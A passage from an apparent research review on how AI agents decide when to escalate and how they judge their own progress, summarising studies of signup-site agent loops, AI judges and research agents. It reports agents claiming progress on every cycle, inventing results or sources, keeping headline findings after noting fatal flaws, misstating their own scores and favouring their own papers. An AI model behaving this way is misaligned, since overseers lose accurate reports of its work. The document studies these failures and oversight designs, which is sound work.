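| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |

The figures over 100% come from extending a straight line beyond the data, and they mean that the model escalates more often than not, however accurate the prediction. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was 25 percentage points more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-nano was 38 points more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini. Upgrading an executor within the same model family could therefore unintentionally change how often it escalates.

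The baseline prompts gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But with a cost ratio of four, a model should escalate only when its predictions are less than 75% accurate. GPT-5-mini would typically act on predictions with accuracies between 53% and 75%, and GPT-5-nano would escalate many between 75% and 91%.

The inferred beliefs were also inaccurate. Average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80% across models, while the accuracy implied by their behavior ranged from 76% to 97%. Models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Large errors in opposite directions could cancel out in a model's average. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of comments.

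Models' estimates of their own accuracy varied more or less independently of the thresholds below which they escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy but still escalated most of the time, because its threshold was even higher. Correcting its overconfidence would have made it escalate more often. The number of escalations is therefore a poor guide to a model's self-assessment, and fixing one fault can make the overall behaviour worse.

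*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) supports the division into belief and threshold. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, they added a pattern of internal activity associated with high or low confidence while the model processed the question. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. About two-thirds of the effect came through changes in confidence, and about a quarter through changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence. So confidence influences whether a model abstains, at least on questions of this kind.

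### What corrected the decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to make the model's decisions match a cost ratio of four. They stated the costs in the prompt, let the model reason for longer, or did both, and measured how often it chose the lower-cost option given the hint.

| Model | Baseline | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
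| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen much. Reasoning without the costs made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because even its lowest setting allows some reasoning.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. The examples for Qwen3.5-9B showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every task and with every wording of the costs, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

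But this success depended on the hint. Without it, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the rest of the calculation correctly. Its score fell to about 84% across all cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of four, where the decision depends most on the exact figure. Fine-tuning had taught the model how to use a reliable estimate of its accuracy, but an agent judging its own work would still need to get that estimate from somewhere.

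### Models that ask at a loss, and models that refuse free help

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) varied the deduction for seeking help much more widely. Seven open models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert with a stated accuracy, for a stated deduction in points. A correct answer earned one point from either source. At the highest deduction, a model that consulted the expert ended with at most −0.5 points even if the expert was correct, while answering alone could never score below zero. The models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions.

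They also largely ignored the expert's quality. Given the models' measured confidence, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% when help was free should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. Yet all seven models were more likely to ask when their confidence was lower. In Shaikh's rule, their decisions varied with B but barely with q or γ. Many could identify and compare the numbers almost perfectly when asked to do only that, so reading them wasn't the main difficulty.

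In another test, the expert was a real, stronger model, Qwen3-32B, which answered trivia questions for eight smaller ones. You et al. used ordinary software instead of the small models to decide when to hand over, applying the cost rule to the same stored answers. Scores rose by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. Using each small model's average accuracy for every question worked just as well as using its confidence on each question. The improvement therefore came from applying the cost rule, with no measurable contribution from better self-knowledge. The range of prices partly explains this, because in 7 of the 18 conditions the costs determined the choice for every question.

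Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, found the opposite error. They offered reasoning models an expert described as free and always correct. With γ = 0 and q = 1, the threshold is 1, so a model should ask unless it is certain. The models still answered 19% to 96% of problems without asking, depending mostly on the task.

Saxena and Upadhyay also added a sentence to the end of a model's reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". Across nine open models, the rate of tool use was a median of 21 percentage points higher with the doubtful sentence than with the confident one. But in the median experiment, only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's actual ability on the problem, 2 points more than chance. Making an executor sound less sure of itself would therefore produce more calls, but the extra calls would be on tasks that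 need them only slightly more often than chance.

Some newer models handle costs much better. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or take over, given the odds and costs. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in 99% of decisions, Claude Sonnet 5 in 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 81%. Sonnet 5 checked its partner's work in 29 of the 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worth the cost. A capable model can evidently apply a threshold correctly when it has the numbers, so the faults that You and colleagues found aren't common to all language models.

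### From one prediction to a long task

The yes-or-no predictions in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study are more like one decision within a long task than like the whole task. Like an agent partway through a task, the model has produced something and must decide whether to go ahead with it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that every tool call or code change contains such a choice, and they list the restriction to binary tasks as a limitation.

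The experiment differs from a long agent task in three ways that affect how far its results carry over. A model making a prediction has no further evidence to wait for, while an agent can run another test before deciding whether to hand over, so it also has to weigh the value of more evidence. The experiment treats the human as always right, but a stronger model may fail on the same task. And an agent on a long task isn't told its odds of success, so it has to estimate them from its own work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for such estimates before they attempted 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model tested overestimated its success rate. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates during longer software repairs, and these often separated successes from failures little better than chance.

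The large differences between models seem to persist in longer work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) lets agents ask a human questions during software and database tasks. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions and GPT 5.3 Codex asked 1.5. On the database tasks, the averages were 6.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.0 for GPT 5.3 Codex. These counts can't show whether GPT 5.3 Codex asks less because it is surer of its work or because it tolerates more risk. Finding out would take a version of the hint experiment in which the agent learns, partway through a task, how often its current approach has worked on similar problems.

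## An agent loop that claimed progress in every cycle

An agent can judge its progress only from what it can read, and on some tasks that doesn't include the information it needs. For example, an agent can't tell from the text of a new headline whether it will bring in customers. Park and Choi (2026) built an experiment around a task of this kind in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* They looked for an error they call a "progress mirage", in which a loop accepts a plausible change as progress although the real result has stayed the same or got worse.

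The idea came from an agent loop that had run for about six weeks on a live consumer website. The loop evaluated 57 of its own cycles and accepted them all, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. Its acceptance rule rewarded new analysis instead of results, which may explain much of this. A single anonymised case can't establish a cause, and Park and Choi offer it only as their motivation.

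### The signup site and its simulated visitors

In the experiment, the agent edits a small signup website to get as many signups as possible. It can change the landing page, the steps a visitor goes through and the marketing text. Many edits might help, but no software test can confirm in advance that a particular one will.

Signups from simulated visitors are the ground truth for progress. After each edit, a program checks four properties of the site: whether the landing page has a clear call to action (a button or link to sign up), how heavy the page is, how many steps signing up takes, and how long the text is. A weighted formula turns these into a probability of signing up, and the program applies it to a fixed group of visitors. The program uses the same random numbers in every cycle of a run, so chance can't cause a fall in signups after an edit. The site started at an average of 33.3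 signups.

Park and Choi also had to make sure the agent could change the count only by changing the site. They ran the agent and the simulator in separate containers, which are isolated environments for software, on two networks with no route between them. The simulator could read the agent's published files, but the agent couldn't open the simulator's records. At the start of every run, they tested the barrier with a secret string on the simulator's server. The test passed only if the program supervising the experiment could retrieve the string and the agent couldn't, even when it had the server's exact address. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

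Each run had six cycles. In each cycle, the agent changed the site, and an evaluator accepted or rejected the change. Accepted changes went live. After a rejection, the site went back to the last accepted version, and the agent received the evaluator's reasons before trying again. A separate monitor recorded the true effect of every change, even in runs where the evaluator never saw that effect.

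### Three evaluators and what each could see

The agent, its tools and its task stayed the same throughout. Only the evaluator changed.

- **Self-report.** The loop accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why.
- **Stronger judge.** A more capable model read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the differences from the live version and its own past verdicts. Its prompt demanded evidence and told it to reject by default. The prompt even warned that decorative additions could make the page heavier and cost signups, which was a hint about the simulator's formula.
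- **Measured outcome.** The loop accepted a change only if the simulated signups rose, and it told the agent the new count and the size of the change.

Each of the three evaluators had three runs totaling 18 cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The counts of accepted changes below follow from the averages Park and Choi report.

| | Self-report | Stronger judge | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
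| Accepted changes that did not help | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Unhelpful changes that it accepted | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Helpful changes that it rejected | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Average signups at the best point | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Average signups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The error in the last column is zero by definition, because an evaluator that accepts only measured increases can't accept a decrease. For the same reason, its site can't end below its best point. The average of 113.0 signups was not guaranteed in this way. The agent's proposals were about equally good in all three groups, with 10 of 18 failing to help in each, and the loop that filtered them by outcome averaged the most signups. But its three runs ended anywhere from 92 to 130 signups. Park and Choi used one agent model and one judge model, and they don't claim that the ranking would hold in a larger experiment.

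### Why 56% and 100% describe the same claims

The agent claimed in all 54 cycles that its change would raise signups, but in 30 of them the change had no effect or lowered signups. So 56% of its claims were false. The false-positive rate, which is the share of those 30 cycles in which the agent claimed progress, was 100%.

The agent claimed progress in every cycle, so f and t in the general relation given earlier are both 1, and the share of claims that are false equals b, the share of cycles without progress. A script that printed "this is an improvement" after each of the same edits would also have been wrong 56% of the time. The 56% therefore measures how often the agent's edits failed to help and contains no information about its judgement.

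One of the self-judged runs shows how misleading the false share can be.

| Cycle | Change | Effect | Signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed two early steps | +14 | 47 |
| 2 | New headline and a clear call to action | +48 | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | +9 | 104 |
| 4 | Praise from users above the button | −6 | 98 |
| 5 | Email field on the landing page | −1 | 97 |
| 6 | A named testimonial | −6 | 91 |

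The agent's claims of progress were all true in the first three cycles and all false in the last three. They became false because the site had run out of easy improvements while the agent kept reporting in the same way. A developer who spot-checked the early claims would have found them correct and might reasonably have stopped checking.

On average over the three runs, signups on the self-judged site fell 19% from its best state, from 95.0 to 76.7. The site still finished with more than twice the signups it began with, so comparing only the start and finish would have made the runs look successful.

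How much weight to give the 56% and the 100% depends partly on how Park and Choi defined an error. In the draft they registered before the experiment, they counted only accepted changes with an effect of exactly zero. Under that definition, all three evaluators would have had no errors, because every unhelpful change that the self-report and the judge accepted did harm. Park and Choi widened the definition to include harmful changes, and they report the results both ways. The wider definition makes more sense for anyone who cares about signups.

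The other is that the agent's claims were closer to forecasts than to reports. The agent explained each edit before the simulator had measured it, and an agent that has just made an edit to raise signups will naturally say that the edit should raise them. It might sometimes have admitted a lack of progress if asked a direct question, such as whether the work had stalled. But in the measured-outcome runs, the agent heard after each cycle whether its last change had worked and still predicted success every time, so knowing about earlier failures evidently didn't make it doubt the next attempt.

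### What the stronger judge got wrong

The judge was much stricter than the self-report, but it made mistakes in both directions. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but signups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It also accepted a short piece of social proof above the button, and signups fell by 10. It rejected two rewrites for possibly breaking links, though they would have added 15 and 16 signups.

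These are reasonable opinions about web design. The judge could work out the page size and text length from the files, but not how much an extra paragraph would reduce signups, because that depended on weights inside the simulator.

One of the judge's errors is debatable. The agent proposed removing the email verification step, and the judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified signups. The simulator counted the change as a gain of 7. Many site owners would agree with the judge, and an evaluator tied to a narrow measure will approve changes like this one.

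The sample is also too small to show how good the judge was. It accepted 5 of the 8 helpful changes and 4 of the 10 unhelpful ones. A judge that picked 9 of the 18 changes at random would do at least that well about a third of the time. The runs it supervised ended with 10 more signups on average than the self-judged runs, but that is again an average over three runs.

Park and Choi designed a simulator in which attractive edits fail, which could make the test unfair, but real experiments suggest that such edits often fail. At Microsoft, about a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse (Kohavi and Dmitriev, 2016). In the simulator, a slightly smaller share of changes, 56%, failed to help. The exact percentages depend on the simulator's weights. If testimonials had increased signups in the simulator,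 a smaller share of the agent's claims would have been false, but the false-positive rate would not have been lower.

### The same judge on a task it could check

Park and Choi included a control task on which they expected the judge to do well. The agent again edited a signup site, but success now meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. Every evaluator received the list.

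The judge no longer made any errors, accepting every change that met a further requirement and rejecting the rest. The self-report was barely more accurate than before, since half of the changes it led the loop to accept achieved nothing. Once the site met all five requirements, the agent kept polishing the wording and adding placeholder text, and the loop accepted these edits too. They did no damage, unlike the bad edits on the original task.

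An earlier version of the setup truncated the judge's input, and 17% of the changes the judge accepted on this task were unproductive. The judge stopped making this error after Park and Choi gave it the full text, the differences from the live version and its earlier verdicts.

They argue that the judge fails when it has no access to the evidence of success. The control fits this explanation, but counting words is also easier than predicting what visitors will do. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving judges the same text with and without the source material it was supposed to respect. On one set of claims, the best of three judges had a balanced accuracy of 58.7% without the source (chance is 50%), while the worst had 77.5% with it. The judges' prices differed by a factor of ten or more, so paying for a better judge did not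 make up for the missing source.

One of their examples closely resembles a false report of being finished. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that it couldn't answer from the passages it had retrieved. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. When the same judge was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a price range per square foot.

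*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that judges were poor at detecting agents' false claims of completion, even when they had the full transcript and the task's specification.

### Whether the numbers or the verdict helped

In the measured-outcome runs, unlike the others, the loop rejected harmful changes. It also told the agent how many signups it had gained or lost, which might have helped the agent choose better edits. To separate the two effects, Park and Choi ran a variant that returned only the verdict. The site ended at an average of 110.0 signups, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers. The share of unhelpful proposals was also similar, at 50% and 56%. Three runs can't rule out some benefit from the numbers, but most of the gain seems to have come from rejecting the harmful changes.

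In an early version of the experiment, rejected changes stayed on the site, and the final results showed no clear difference between the evaluators. Better information about progress improved the outcome only when the loop acted on it.

### Would a rule for calling help have fired?

Park and Choi's loop never called a stronger model, so what their results mean for escalation is an inference. The agent claimed progress in all six cycles of all nine runs. A rule that escalates after a set number of consecutive cycles without claimed progress would never have triggered, even if that number were one. In the earlier formula for the success of the whole system, a false-positive rate of 1 reduces the stronger model's contribution to zero, however good that model is.

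Working software uses similar rules. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes a team of agents led by a manager model, which assesses in every round whether the team is making progress. A counter goes up when the team is not progressing or is going in circles, according to the manager, and past a set limit the manager revises its plan. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced a stable version of the same pattern, with an example that sets the limit to three. The pattern does not switch to a stronger model at the limit, though a developer could use the same counter to trigger escalation. The manager is separate from the agents doing the work, so it is more like Park and Choi's judge than their self-report, but it too bases its assessment on the plan and the conversation.

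An accurate signal alone would not have saved the run described above. A counter based on measured signups would have reached three only at the end of the sixth cycle, when the agent had no cycles left. The system would have had to escalate after the first or second failure. In a longer run, such a low limit would cause more needless escalations, because a single failed edit doesn't mean the agent is stuck.

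Some triggers are based on the agent's actions rather than its claims. *Auto-Router*, by Khalil, describes one for LiteLLM, software that distributes requests among models. It moves a task to a stronger model when the latest tool call has repeated or failed at least three times among the last six calls. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* counts repeats of the same call. Once the count reaches a limit, it can run the next turn on a stronger model or consult one. According to its documentation, the detector misses loops in which the inputs change, so it would probably have missed Park and Choi's agent, which kept trying new edits that didn't work.

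### What a stronger model could see when called

The judge could serve as the trigger, with the agent escalating whenever the judge rejects a change. Over the judge's 18 cycles, this would have led to nine escalations, six after unhelpful changes and three after helpful ones, and would have missed the other four unhelpful changes. Of the changes the judge accepted, 44% were unhelpful, only slightly better than the self-report's 56%, but the judge looks far better as a trigger because it misses 40% of the unhelpful changes and the self-report misses all of them. However, the judge was already a stronger model than the agent and read the whole site each time, so using it this way would mean paying for a stronger model in every cycle.

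A similar problem remains if the stronger model gives only occasional advice. Anthropic's advisor reads the conversation but has no tools, so on the signup task it would have seen the same persuasive explanations as Park and Choi's judge and no signup count. It would therefore probably share part of the executor's error. It is unknown how large that part would be, because Park and Choi tested only grading the last edit, which is a different task from advising on the next one.

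Advice from a model that lacks the evidence can do harm. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers on an instruction-following test. The answers met 84% of the constraints before revision, but only 70% after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. They met 87% when the model was simply told to revise, and 90% when it was given an exact list of the failed constraints. Most real deployments wouldn't hide the whole task from the judge, but a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did almost as much damage. That could easily happen when the constraints are in a system prompt that nobody passes to the judge.

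Developers can often avoid this by putting the missing evidence where the evaluator will find it. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a Claude Code command that keeps Claude working until a stated condition holds. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the conversation and decides whether the condition is met. It can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, such as a test suite that passes. A signup target could also work, provided that Claude queried the real signup data and the result appeared in the conversation. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) goes further and has the evaluator fetch the evidence. It argues that a judge can't establish the state of a file or database from the supplied text alone, and needs to reread the file, query the database or repeat the critical steps before it decides.

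The measurement would be much less dependable on a live website than in Park and Choi's simulator, which responded at once and without noise. A page that gets 1,000 visitors a week and turns 5% of them into signups would average 50 signups, and a change that improved this by 10% would add five. Chance alone typically moves the count by about ten from one week to the next, so the total would fail to rise after the improvement roughly three times in ten. In those cases, a trigger based on one week's figures would call the stronger model even though the executor was doing well. Waiting for more visitors would make this less likely but would leave a failing executor running longer.

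## How research agents judge their own results

A research agent plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results, so it often has to build the measurement as well as interpret it. In many of these experiments, random variation can hide a real improvement, as it can for weeks on a live website. If an agent trains a model and the score rises by two points, the method may be better, but the run may also have been lucky, the comparison may have been unfair, or the score may measure something other than what the task asked for.

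### Why a better score may not be progress

Many research loops keep a change whenever it scores higher than the current version on a test set. Suppose an agent writes five new prompts, all exactly as good as the current one, and scores all six on the same questions. Each prompt is equally likely to score highest, so, ignoring ties, the loop will accept a change that improves nothing five times in six.

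*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how small a difference such a test can detect. The typical error is √(v/n), where n is the number of questions and v is the variance of the difference on a single question. In the paper's experiments, v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2. With 100 questions and v = 0.1, the error is about 3 percentage points, so a measured gain of 2 points is weak evidence of improvement.

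Human researchers also misread noise in their results. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of training agents by reinforcement learning, corrects a claim from an earlier draft, which had treated one trained model's score of 0 out of 14 as a limit of the method. Repeating the same training with five random seeds gave success rates from 0% to 86%, so the first result had missed an improvement because of random variation between runs.

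Repeating an experiment doesn't expose an unfair comparison, because an agent that sets up a rival method badly will see its own method win every time. Repetition also doesn't help when the agent measures the wrong thing. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can raise average accuracy while making results worse for a subgroup that the project was supposed to protect. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) lists many self-improvement studies whose gains faded under a stricter check. In one, a model's evaluation of its own work showed gains, while scores on benchmarks that run the output fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

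No published study seems to report a false-positive rate for research agents' claims of progress or compare that rate between frameworks. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which has agents try to rediscover published findings, sorts their false claims by type. Depending on the agent, between 76% and 95% of the false claims either contradicted the published finding or didn't address the question. These percentages are shares of the false claims, so they don't measure how often an unsuccessful agent claims success.

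### 800 research runs and 45 ways to fail

AutoResearchEval provides the largest body of evidence on how research agents check their own work. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built its 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. For each task, the agent got a summary of earlier research and an open question, but not the method or findings of the paper that addressed the question. Working alone, the agent then planned the study, searched the literature, ran experiments, analysed the results, wrote a report and reviewed it. Thirty tasks had a numerical target, such as the best result by human researchers. The other 70 were open-ended, and the agent got no feedback from the environment on whether it was making progress.

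Eight combinations of framework and model attempted every task once, for 800 runs averaging 92 steps.

| Framework | Models |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.7-Max |
| Codex | GPT-5 mini |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.5 Flash |

Experts read complete runs, including the code, logs and data, and grouped the faults they saw into 45 patterns. Three experts then independently labelled a sample of 50 runs and refined the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Labelling all 800 runs by hand was impractical, so Fei and colleagues built an AI judge that could open every file and run code. It had to support each fault with evidence, such as a log line or an exact number. On the 50 sample runs, the judge found 81% of the faults the experts had found, compared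 with 64% for a single model call that saw only the transcript. Of the faults the judge reported, 85% matched the experts' findings.

The judge recorded 12,712 faults, about 16 per run. Only 8% were crashes or other engineering problems. Totals ranged only from 1,396 for Opus 4.8 to 1,818 for Qwen3.7-Max, but the combinations differed much more in how often they invented results or evidence. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each invented results in 3 of their 100 runs, and Qwen3.7-Max did so in 36. GLM-5.2 invented sources or other evidence in 13 runs, and GPT-5 mini in 61. Claims that the agent's own files didn't support were about equally common in all eight combinations.

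Fei and colleagues conclude that the underlying weakness lies in the models and not in any particular framework, because the same patterns recur in every combination of model and framework. Their design can't establish this because no model ran in more than one framework, so the effect of Codex can't be separated from that of GPT-5 mini, or the effect of Gemini CLI from that of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Comparing the six models run in Claude Code does show differences between models, but a fault that appears in every combination could still come from something the frameworks share. One possibility, which Fei and colleagues raise, is that nothing in these systems forces the report to change when the agent's review finds a problem.

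### Finding the flaw and reporting the result anyway

In the most common pattern, which appeared in 660 of the 800 analyses (82.5%), the agent identifies a critical problem while reviewing its own work but reports the conclusion unchanged.

One task asked whether a small, interpretable model could beat a neural network at forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems. The agent reported that its small model had won by 22.4%. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, when the agent itself had noted that more than 60% is typical. In its review section the agent wrote that this baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable". The abstract still opened with the 22.4%. Retraining the network would have tested the claim, and so would a one-line comparison with a naive forecast that repeats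 the last value. (Fei and colleagues file this run under a closely related pattern, in which the agent leaves evidence against its conclusion unaddressed.)

This agent judged its work correctly but didn't act on that judgement. It stated its doubt in the review section of its report, whereas the agent in the signup experiment never expressed a doubt for a rule to detect. A trigger based on the review section would have called the stronger model with an accurate description of the problem, but one based on the abstract or on an admission of failure would not have fired.

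Fei and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a system could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. Such a rule would have stopped at least four in five runs. That is useful only if agents write down fewer fatal flaws when the work is sound, and AutoResearchEval doesn't show whether they do.

The 82.5% is a share of all runs, whereas a false-positive rate is a share of the runs without real success. The figure also leaves out runs in which the agent missed the flaw altogether. Suppose all 800 runs had failed. If the agents noticed a fatal flaw every time and withdrew the conclusion in 140 runs, they would have claimed success in 660, a false-positive rate of 82.5%. If they claimed success in all 800 and noticed the flaw in only 660, the rate would be 100%. In both cases, the agents noticed a flaw and still claimed success in 82.5% of runs. A false-positive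 rate is also harder to estimate for the open-ended tasks, because Fei and colleagues judged the rigour of that work and not whether the conclusion was true.

The 82.5% figure is also less certain than the count suggests, because the pattern belongs to a group of faults that leave fewer concrete traces. Fei and colleagues are less confident in their labels for that group.

In another run, an agent correctly identified what was holding its score down but then worked mainly on something else. The task contained six problems, and the score was the average improvement over a published reference. After four attempts the average was −2.03, almost entirely because one problem scored −12.1. The agent named that problem in its log as the dominant one. It tried once to improve it, failed, and went back to a problem on which it already beat the reference, raising that score from +0.38 to +0.79. This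 raised the average to −1.96, whereas halving the shortfall on the worst problem would have raised it by about 1. The agent also claimed in its log that it beat the reference on five of the six problems, although its own scores showed four. A trigger based on a rising score would have correctly detected some progress in this run.

### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had human experts judge an agent's finished research, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They took one question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is facing data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question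 for six days in OpenClaw, an open-source framework, with $3,000 of model usage and extra computing for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference submission. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents could send drafts to a separate instance of the model, which saw only the draft and a review form. Both papers were poor, and over fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it was too mild. It mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright, and it listed decisive faults, such as hand-picked data, among many minor ones. Because the experiment included no good paper, it can't show whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

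The agents responded to these reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The two agents also made opposite errors about which ideas were working. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets that could easily have missed a real effect. The agent on the personas question had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but after five hours it dropped two of them because the first had produced some basic positive results. The agent on the tabular question considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours and never changed direction again, though it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could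 work. Viet Nguyen, one of the researchers who had set the question, called that step "a huge leap". Making an agent more doubtful in general wouldn't fix both errors, because the agents were already too quick to doubt their early ideas.

The design may have contributed to this. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they were stuck, and the experts knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews and logs, except those that would reveal the still-unpublished paper.

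The agents had no stronger model to call, so any conclusion about escalation is an inference. On the tabular question, all ten rounds of review and revision ended in a weak reject, so a rule that escalated after three consecutive rejections would have triggered. It is less clear whether escalation would have helped. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated that question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the new agent showed nearly all the same failures, though it found a dataset with real-world shifts. The rerun changed both the model and the framework, so we can't separate their effects, but a fault specific to OpenClaw is an unlikely explanation for the shared failures.

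The main agents were better at checking other agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent misreported results, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught every one.

### Self-review beside outside review

ResearchArena, from *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has 117 papers, enough to compare an agent's opinion of its own work with outside opinions. Three coding agents each wrote 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Kimi Code on K2.5 and Claude Code on Opus 4.6. Each agent then scored all 117 papers from 0 to 10, with access to the code and logs.

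| Papers by | Claude Code's score | Codex's score | Kimi Code's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 (own) | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Codex | 4.0 | 3.9 (own) | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code | 3.2 | 1.9 | 5.0 (own) |

Kimi Code gave its own papers about twice the average score that the other two agents gave them. But it scored every agent's papers generously, and all three agents ranked Kimi Code's papers last. Its inflated scores are enough to defeat a trigger with a fixed threshold, even though its ranking was sound. If a system called a stronger model for papers scoring below 4, the average Kimi Code paper would be escalated under either of the other agents' scores but not under Kimi Code's own.

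Claude Code and Codex each preferred their own papers. Codex, the strictest reviewer, rated its own papers a point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers rated Codex's papers about half a point below Claude Code's. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences to how severe each reviewer is in general, and the table supports that. Codex may also have favoured itself a little, or it may give more weight to accuracy. A manual check reported on the study's project page, *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, found that both the results and the described set-up disagreed with the underlying files in 2 of Codex's 39 papers, 12 of Claude Code's and 30 of Kimi Code's.

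The agents also scored their own work as they went and revised it if the score fell below a threshold. After revision, Kimi Code's scores for its own experiments rose 91% of the time, by an average of 2.2 points over all rounds. This was nearly the same as Claude Code's result, though the outside reviews give no evidence that the two agents' experiments were equally good. Part of the rise would be illusory even with an unbiased reviewer, because scores are noisy and the agent revises only after a low one, so the next score will tend to be higher whether or not the work has improved. Zhang and colleagues had no outside scores from before and after each revision, so a false-positive rate for these judgements can't be calculated from their data.

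An outside reviewer can be unreliable too. Zhang and colleagues also used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated service that reads only the manuscript. By their reading, its reviews favoured accepting 76 of 100 papers that the ICLR conference had accepted and 52 of 100 that it had rejected, a false-positive rate of 52% if the conference decisions are treated as ground truth. The service was the most lenient reviewer available in the shadow evaluations, and both agents gave too much weight to its early recommendations to accept and cited them in their final reports.

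All three agents' average scores were 0.4 to 0.9 points lower when the reviewers could see the code and logs than when they saw only the manuscript. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

### Forecasting the outcome of an experiment

A simpler task is to predict whether a planned experiment will come out as hoped. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language technology and asked for five small follow-up experiments per paper. For each experiment, the model named a statistic, set a threshold and stated the probability that the result would pass it. A separate agent then ran every experiment, and Kanke repeated that agent's evaluation on a fresh machine to check whether the result passed. This gave 415 forecasts, nearly all with a known outcome.

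Kanke graded the forecasts by Brier score, where lower is better. Always forecasting the overall pass rate p scores p(1 − p), which gives a rough baseline for each model.

| Model | Results that passed | Constant forecast | Agent's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.199 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.210 | 0.169 |
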